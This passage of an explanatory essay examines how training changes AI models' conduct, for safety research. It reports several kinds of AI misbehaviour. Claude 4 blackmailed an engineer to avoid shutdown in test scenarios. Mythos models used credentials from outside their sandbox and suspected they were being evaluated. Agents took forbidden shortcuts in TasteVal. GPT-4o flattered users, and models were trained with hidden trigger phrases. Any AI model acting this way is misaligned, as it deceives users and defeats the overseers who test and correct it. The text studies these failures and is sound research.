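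In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the scoring programs and rules and set the 40-hour limit. An auditing agent checked every submission for forbidden shortcuts, and people confirmed each violation before discarding the submission. The most common violation was training on the data reserved for checking progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the models made their own tests in almost every run. Claude Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly, and the model could not discover this from its own experiments.

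## How the conduct of present models responds to tuning

TasteVal's agents could tune models efficiently because each task came with a score. Developers who tune a model's conduct have a harder job because nobody has a formula for how well a model treats people. Since 2025, several groups have described in detail what happened when they tried, including cases where a change made for one purpose altered something unrelated.

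### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. Reinforcement learning at OpenAI combines several reward signals, which score an answer on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and one of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial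 on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three new changes shifts the balance 1.2 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 1.8 points with any one change and by 0.6 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, and training starts to favour it. The points add up, but each change's effect on the model's conduct depends on whether the other two are present.

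OpenAI tested the combination before releasing it, and most of the results looked good. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Wentworth had warned that training on approval favours the faults people overlook. OpenAI used approval as part of both the training and the test, so the test was likely to miss the same faults.

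OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process. Trial and error worked here because users could see the fault and OpenAI could return to an older version. The evidence that coupling caused the fault is weaker, because OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removes the changes one at a time.

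### Six thousand examples of insecure code

A controlled experiment provides better evidence of unexpected side effects. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example expressing hostility to people or recommending something dangerous. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

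*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers trained on secure code, or when they trained on the same kind of insecure code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class. Flawed code alone therefore does not explain the effect, which depends on the assistant appearing to deceive someone.

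Betley's team also trained models to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. These models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time when the phrase was present, and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. A tester who did not know the phrase would almost certainly have missed the problem.

Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and training on secretly flawed code makes it imitate the kind who would write it. In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared activity inside a model before and after this kind of training. They found a pattern that was most active on text associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them.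 Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that the new training erodes the effects of earlier alignment training. It found a direction in the model's internal activity that insecure code and misaligned answers share. Both accounts hold that something shared inside the network links the code to the misaligned answers. But Betley's team also saw the effect in a model that had never gone through post-training. Erosion can't easily explain that result, because the model had no alignment training to erode.

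In emergent misalignment, the insecure and educational examples differ only in their requests, yet the resulting models behave very differently. This seems to fit the jagged design-to-behaviour map that Loosemore expected, but the map may look smoother with the right measure. If Wang's team is right, an engineer should pay attention to how far the examples push the model towards a certain type of character, and much less to how many words differ.

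In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found the effect in small models, with as few as 500 million weights, and also produced it with other narrow data, such as bad medical advice. Researchers can therefore study it with little computing power, but they do not yet have a rule like μP's for predicting the rate in a large model from the rate in a small one.

### Training that carries over

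Broad side effects can also help developers, if training on a few good examples improves conduct in situations the examples do not cover. Anthropic relied on this when it tried to correct its Claude 4 models, which in fictional test scenarios sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model used tools and acted on its own.

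They first tried training a model on situations much like the tests. Each of about 10,000 examples gave an AI assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the assistant always declined. This helped surprisingly little. They then tried answers that explained the ethical reasons for declining. Finally, they trained on conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

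| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like situations, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like situations, assistant also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice was about 28 times as efficient as training on the test-like examples. It also improved the model's results on a separate automated audit. Training on test-like situations reduced misalignment in the tests, but not in audits kept separate from the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been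 trained this way.

Developers who train a model on a test can therefore make the test unreliable without fixing the model. An unreliable test is worse than none if people still trust it. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. An engineer who tried only that version might have concluded that training on advice doesn't work.

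Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. It cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and the benefits persisted through reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises helped too, even though the tools were useless for the task. Kutasov and colleagues call several of these results surprising. The effects are large and the comparisons fairly direct, so this is good evidence that trial and error can improve conduct, but the researchers could not have predicted much of it.

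AI agents can do some of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one processor, checked the scores and tried again. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. All ten faults already had public benchmarks, whereas OpenAI's release process lacked one for sycophancy.

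### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

Results from Anthropic's newest models also suggest that iteration works. Anthropic tested the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Lower ability does not simply explain the drop, since Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws on a benchmark of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

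Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that only some training carried over. But Lindsey was writing seven months later, about newer models, and his description suggests that methods that carry over are still the exception.

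Mythos 5.2 also voices suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it is being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also looks for such suspicion inside the model, because it may affect a decision without appearing in the written reasoning. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

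The size of the effect matters. Let a be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, t its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios, and u its rate in the others. The measured rate is then

m = (1 − a)u + at

In the worst case for Anthropic, the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, so t = 0 and u = m/(1 − a). With m = 3.1% and a = 43%, u would be 5.4%, still far below 39%. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. With the same m and a = 96%, u would be 78%.

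Neither figure estimates how Mythos 5.2 actually behaves, because the percentages come from different tests and a model that considers whether it is being tested may act just as it would have anyway. The institute has some evidence of this from a cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 acted against a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person, the rate of misconduct did not fall. Still, the calculation shows that a low score means little until somebody measures how the suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour.

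Lindsey adds that Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so testers who read only what the model writes will miss more of what leads to its decisions. Anthropic's interpretability researchers now put more effort into inspecting the model's internal activity.

### Predicting conduct before training

Aircraft designers could choose a propeller from Durand's curves before they built it. People who tune a model's conduct would benefit from a similar way to predict what kind of model a set of training examples will produce. Researchers could not do this by intuition in early 2025. Before publishing their results, Betley's team mixed them into a longer list of possible outcomes and asked other researchers how surprising each one was. They found the real results very surprising.

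Later that year, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, took a step towards prediction. They ran a model with instructions that brought out a trait, such as sycophancy, and again with instructions that suppressed it. The difference in average internal activity gave them a direction v for the trait, which they called a persona vector. For each training example, with request x and answer y, they compared the activity that went with y and with y′, the answer the model would have given by itself. Averaged over n examples, the predicted push towards the trait is

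Δ = (1/n) Σ [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

where a is the average internal activity over an answer, and v has length 1. If Δ for sycophancy is large, the examples are more sycophantic than the model's usual answers, in the model's own terms. In models with 7 and 8 billion weights, datasets with a higher Δ generally produced more of the trait after training. The researchers could calculate Δ without training the model at all.

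This method is the closest thing to a coarse theory of conduct, because it predicts an average tendency and ignores individual answers. Unlike a theory of loss, it requires someone to name the trait before looking for it. OpenAI's experts had discussed sycophancy before April 2025, so they could have looked for it, but nobody was looking for general hostility in a dataset of insecure code. The method also needs a fixed set of answers, but in reinforcement learning the answers change as the model changes, and much of the trouble with GPT-4o came from how rewards combined.

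Theorists have proved at least one result that bears on conduct. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although nothing in the numbers referred to owls. This happened only when both models had started from the same, or nearly the same, weights.

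The reason is simplest for very small changes. Let d be the difference between the weights of the model that writes the numbers and the shared starting weights, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jd. If the copy takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap of that movement with the original change is

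d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the copy never moves away from the other model's change, d, whatever text it trains on. If d came from a small step of training towards some goal, the copy moves towards that goal too, or at least not away from it. A fact about conduct therefore follows from the training rule, which Loosemore would not have expected anyone to show. But the result gives only the direction of the change, and only for a small step from shared weights.

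Engineers still have to run experiments to predict the effects of other changes. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict the methods' effects in new settings.

### What researchers can guarantee

Some researchers want guarantees about how an AI will behave, not only predictions. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI will meet the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it will. The British research agency ARIA put £59 million into a similar programme.

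Proving facts about a network's behavior suits narrow systems. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units and took in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that within a certain range of inputs, one network always advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and coming from the left. Engineers could write an exact version of that rule because the inputs are physical quantities with known meanings.

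Nobody can yet write such a rule against sycophancy, because whether praise is flattery depends on whether the person's work is good. A verifier would also need a world model that includes people's work and how they respond to advice. By early 2026, research on Guaranteed Safe AI had produced a framework and some tools, but no guarantee about how a general-purpose language model will treat people.

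Proofs are difficult even for transformers that do something simple. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers that pick out the largest of a few numbers. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for larger networks. The researchers shortened the proofs by using what they knew about how the networks work. But where a network's small errors followed no pattern, they had to assume the worst about each, and together these assumptions made the bound much weaker.

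The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, seeks a good estimate instead of a proof. Its researchers assume that quantities inside a network are unrelated unless they find a reason to think otherwise, as physicists do with gas molecules. They hope to use the network's structure to estimate how often it will do something too rare for tests to find.

In 2024, ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several methods for estimating the chance that a language model would produce a particular token on random text. The models had one to four layers, and the true chances were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as running the model 65,536 times, so plain testing would usually find nothing. The best method searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected for how unusual those inputs were.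 It beat methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. This is useful progress on rare failures, but the winning method was still a way of testing, though a cleverer one, and engineers have to know which output to look for.

ARC hopes to calculate a network's behaviour from its structure, but this work is at an early stage. In January 2026, it published a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, and it could fully explain only a few of the smallest. A network that treats people well or badly has billions of weights. One network in the collection, with 432 weights, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with about 95% accuracy. ARC wants to explain this network well enough to calculate that accuracy at least as precisely as testing would with the same computation.

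### How the evidence bears on the theory-first argument

Yudkowsky's case against relying on trial and error has three premises: some errors are irreversible, tests differ from dangerous conditions, and a system may behave differently because it is being tested. The evidence from present models bears much more on some of these premises than on others.

Models' awareness of being tested is the strongest evidence for the premise about tested behaviour. In 2015 this awareness was a prediction about future systems, and Anthropic now measures it in models on sale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as a limitation of the company's argument that its models are safe, since models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. Betley's experiment with a trigger phrase separately shows that a model can pass every test that lacks the phrase and still misbehave often when someone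 uses it.

The gap between tests and use is also real, but in some places it is smaller than the argument suggests. GPT-4o passed its tests but flattered its users, and training in chats did not prepare Claude 4 to act with tools. But training on advice improved conduct in situations very unlike those in training, and the automated researchers' methods carried over to somewhat larger models, by a factor of 4.7. That factor is small compared with the 168 between Greg Yang's proxy and his large model, so the result is weak evidence about much more powerful systems. The risk report also lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

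None of these cases tests the premise about irreversible errors. OpenAI could restore an old model, and Betley's team trained its models as experiments. Kutasov and colleagues write that models are not yet capable enough for failures such as a tendency to blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. Iteration has therefore succeeded so far under conditions in which even Yudkowsky could expect it to work. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, takes much the same view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

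Incidents can change a developer's estimate of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from the company's earlier rating of very low. The change reflects greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A developer that learns from such failures is applying trial and error to its safety argument as well as to its models, which is sensible as long as the failures stay small.

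The theory-first argument also assumes that a theory could predict conduct where tests cannot, and this assumption has gained much less support. Persona vectors are the most practical tool for predicting conduct before training, but researchers find them by measurement and must already know which trait concerns them. An engineer could use them today to screen a dataset for sycophancy, but would still need tests or users to find a fault that nobody had anticipated.
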